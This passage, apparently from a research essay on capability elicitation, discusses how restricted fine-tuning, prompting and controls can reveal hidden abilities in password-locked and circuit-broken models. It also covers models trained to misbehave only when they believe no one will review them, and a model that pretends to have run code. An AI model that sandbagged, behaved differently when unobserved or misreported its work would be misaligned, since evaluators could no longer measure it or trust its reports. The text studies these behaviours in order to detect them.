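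These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it usually is. The researchers had trained the models to be good at the tasks they hid, so the hidden skill was unusually prominent. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

Greenblatt and colleagues changed every weight in all of their fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether small updates can recover hidden abilities. Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the weights. Prompting recovered hidden multiple-choice ability, both in ordinary password-locked models and in a more robust "circuit-broken" kind. Steering vectors failed. Only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability to write code in a circuit-broken model.

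*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares restricted and full fine-tuning on models of both kinds. Its own method, a much smaller update than LoRA, rescales the outputs of selected attention heads and adds a rank-one correction to each. The table gives accuracy, with the standard deviation over five runs for the methods that involve training.

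| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| LoRA | 39.2% ± 11.9 | 21.5% ± 11.0 | 55.2% ± 5.2 | 34.0% ± 10.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% ± 17.1 | 17.8% ± 4.2 | 58.4% ± 2.3 | 29.4% ± 10.7 |
| Selected heads | 52.3% ± 1.0 | 51.6% ± 1.7 | 57.1% ± 3.2 | 39.2% ± 5.8 |

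LoRA would pass the sufficiency test on the locked instruct model because it did at least as well as full fine-tuning. But neither method recovered most of the ability, since five examples in the prompt brought the same model to 51.4%. An evaluator who compared only LoRA and full fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that the small update had recovered everything. The ceiling should therefore be the best score from any method, including prompting.

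Full fine-tuning did surprisingly badly here, given how effective Greenblatt and colleagues found it. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used small sets, sometimes as few as four or sixteen demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues' multiple-choice models needed hundreds. The runs also varied so much that most of the differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning could be noise.

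The success of the selected heads is encouraging for small updates, but a bit count should include the information used to select them. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads by comparing the model's activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it underperformed, so the choice itself contains information about how the model hides its ability.

### Adding controls to the sweep

None of those experiments included a model without the ability, so they can't show how often the test passes when it shouldn't. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) included such models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They gave versions of Qwen3-8B bad habits, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appear only when the system prompt suggests nobody will review the answer. Each version had a matched control that always behaved well, and ten prompting attacks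 failed to distinguish the two.

The researchers then trained a random selection of each model's weights on 450 examples of the habit, without the telltale system prompt. Training very few weights taught neither model the habit, while full fine-tuning taught it to both. Between these extremes, usually at 3% to 10% of the weights, the model with the hidden habit showed it much more strongly than the control.

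Five percent of 8 billion weights is 400 million, more than enough to hold the content of 450 examples, so nobody could argue that the update was too small to teach the habit. All the evidence comes from the control, which received the same update and learned less. An evaluator with a good control can therefore learn something even from a large update.

Kane and colleagues also tested for habits that nobody had planted. Other researchers had searched for prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B misbehave, and found some that make it pretend to have run code but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of a LoRA adapter gave 64% of the whole adapter's score for pretending to run code, and 0% for the other two habits. The zeros may partly reflect resistance to learning those habits rather than their absence, because safety training presumably makes it harder to teach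 a model to recommend drugs.

These are habits rather than abilities, since any of the models could probably misbehave if told to. The method's error rates are also unknown, as Kane and colleagues acknowledge. It distinguished all five models with planted habits from their controls, and seven models in another collection from their base model. But twelve successes out of twelve are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. An auditor would also have to choose the size of the update without knowing where the difference would appear.

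### Turning a pass into a probability

A verdict depends on how often a latent ability passes the test and how often an absent one does. Models with known hidden abilities help to estimate the first rate, and controls help to estimate the second. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that an ability is latent. A latent ability would pass with probability 0.8 and an absent one with probability 0.1. After a pass, the probability that the ability was latent is

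$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.1} = 89\%$$

If an absent ability would pass with probability 0.6, the same result gives a probability of 0.8/1.4, or 57%, that the ability was latent, which is only slightly above the starting 50%. The adapter and its score are the same in both cases.

Each control can lower the second probability by ruling out a way to pass without the ability:

| What the evaluator has established | Chance of a pass if absent | Probability of latency after a pass |
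|---|---|---|
| A fair match with full fine-tuning | 0.6 | 57% |
| The update also fails on an untrained network | 0.4 | 67% |
| It also fails on an earlier checkpoint and on an invented task of the same form | 0.2 | 80% |
| It also holds far fewer bits than the task requires | 0.1 | 89% |

Normalising the format also lowers the second probability, because the model can no longer pass just by learning the format. Training on scrambled labels helps if the update can't fit them, because memorisation is then a less likely explanation for a pass.

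Repeating the successful run doesn't help in the same way. If the adapter is large enough to teach the task, it will probably teach it with every random seed. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds and gives a pass a probability of 0.8 if the capability was latent and 0.6 if it wasn't. Treating three passes as independent would raise the probability of latency to 70%, when the right answer might still be close to the 57% that one pass supports.

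The result also depends on the prior probability that the capability was latent. Suppose the chance of a pass is 0.8 if the capability was latent and 0.1 if it wasn't. With a prior of 10% instead of 50%, a pass raises the probability that it was latent to only 47%.

How much a failure lowers the probability of latency depends mostly on how likely a latent ability is to pass. If a latent ability would pass 80% of the time and a non-latent one 10%, a failure lowers the probability of latency from 50% to 18%. But if training is so unreliable that a latent ability would pass only 30% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 44%. The LoRA runs on password-locked models suggest that training can be this unreliable.

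### Restricted students in weak-to-strong experiments

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the evaluator can train the strong student on the weak supervisor's labels by changing every weight, adding low-rank adapters, or training only the output layer. Each of these students needs its own ceiling, a copy trained the same way on correct labels. Otherwise a drop in performance caused by restricted training would look like one caused by bad labels.

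If all three students beat the supervisor by similar amounts, the right answers were probably easy to read from the strong model's last layer, and the labels mainly had to indicate which question to answer. This pattern fits elicitation best. If the low-rank student performs about as well as the fully trained one but the output-layer student doesn't, the task required some change to the model's internal processing. That change might have connected information already in the model or added something new.

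If full training does clearly better than both restricted methods after careful tuning, the labels may have taught the student more than a small update could hold. Sorting the gains by which models had answered correctly, as Goel and colleagues did, would help check this. If a restricted student does better than the fully trained one, it most likely copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is not evidence that the ability was latent.

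Burns and colleagues ran parts of this comparison. On a selection of their language tasks, training only the output layer on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. Guessing gives 50%, so training the output layer alone achieved 69% of full fine-tuning's gain over chance (22 of 32 points). With weak labels, students trained only at the output layer showed much the same trends as fully trained ones but were less accurate.

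Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole student on weak labels, then fitted a new output layer to correct ones. This reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. Training on weak labels had evidently made the right answers easier to read from the last layer. They interpret this as making the concept more prominent, which fits elicitation. But the weak labels were right more often than not, so they could also have taught the student something.

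An experiment with images separates more cleanly what the student already had from what the labels supplied. AlexNet labelled photographs for two networks that had learned from images without class labels. Both networks were frozen except for their output layers.

| Student | Supervisor | Student on weak labels | Student on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
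| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The visual features in these students can't have come from AlexNet. But the students had never been trained on the 1,000 class names, so the output layer, which has about 2 million weights in ResNet-50, had to learn which features go with which name. So the features were latent, but the ability to classify photographs was partly taught.

There is little evidence on low-rank students. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA, hoping it would stop the student from copying its supervisor, but no rank they tried improved on full fine-tuning. They don't report the scores, so it isn't clear whether the low-rank students matched the fully fine-tuned ones or did worse. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports PGR for Llama and Mistral models fine-tuned with LoRA, but it has no fully fine-tuned students for comparison,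 so those figures can't show what the low-rank restriction changed.

Beating the supervisor is not enough to show that an ability was latent. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random ones, output-layer students became substantially more accurate than the labels they learned from. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, so a student with no latent ability could also improve on its labels, and the untrained-network control is just as necessary here.

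A failure doesn't show that the ability was absent, either. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so the student could repeat it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, although the strong model had the same knowledge as before. Repeating a word from the prompt is such a simple rule that the model could probably learn it through even a very small update, so restricting the update wouldn't reliably prevent this failure.

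Theory doesn't yet settle which pattern to expect. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) starts from the finding that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, and relates weak-to-strong gains to that dimension and to the correlation between student and teacher. On this account, a student's advantage could come partly from making different errors than its teacher, not only from knowing more. In the model of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student picks up the teacher's specialised skill in a single step of gradient descent, so even extremely brief training on weak labels can teach a skill.

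### What the evaluator may say

A verdict should name the task, the model and the update, and be worded no more strongly than the controls allow. For example, BitFit's result on movie-review sentiment supports only the claim that a small update can reach the ability, while the thirteen-parameter adapter supports a much stronger claim about arithmetic.

Each of the last three rows below adds to the results in the row before it.

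| Results | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| No method raises the score, including prompting and full fine-tuning | "Not found by these methods" |
| The small update falls short, by more as the data grows, and a higher rank closes the gap | "Mostly taught by fine-tuning" |
| The small update matches a well-tuned ceiling, but the untrained network also passes or nobody tested one | "Reachable by a small update" |
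| The untrained network fails | "Reachable by a small update because of pretraining" |
| An earlier checkpoint and an invented task of the same form also fail | "Probably present in large part" |
| The update holds far too few bits to specify the task, and the gain carries over to held-out variants | "Already present" |
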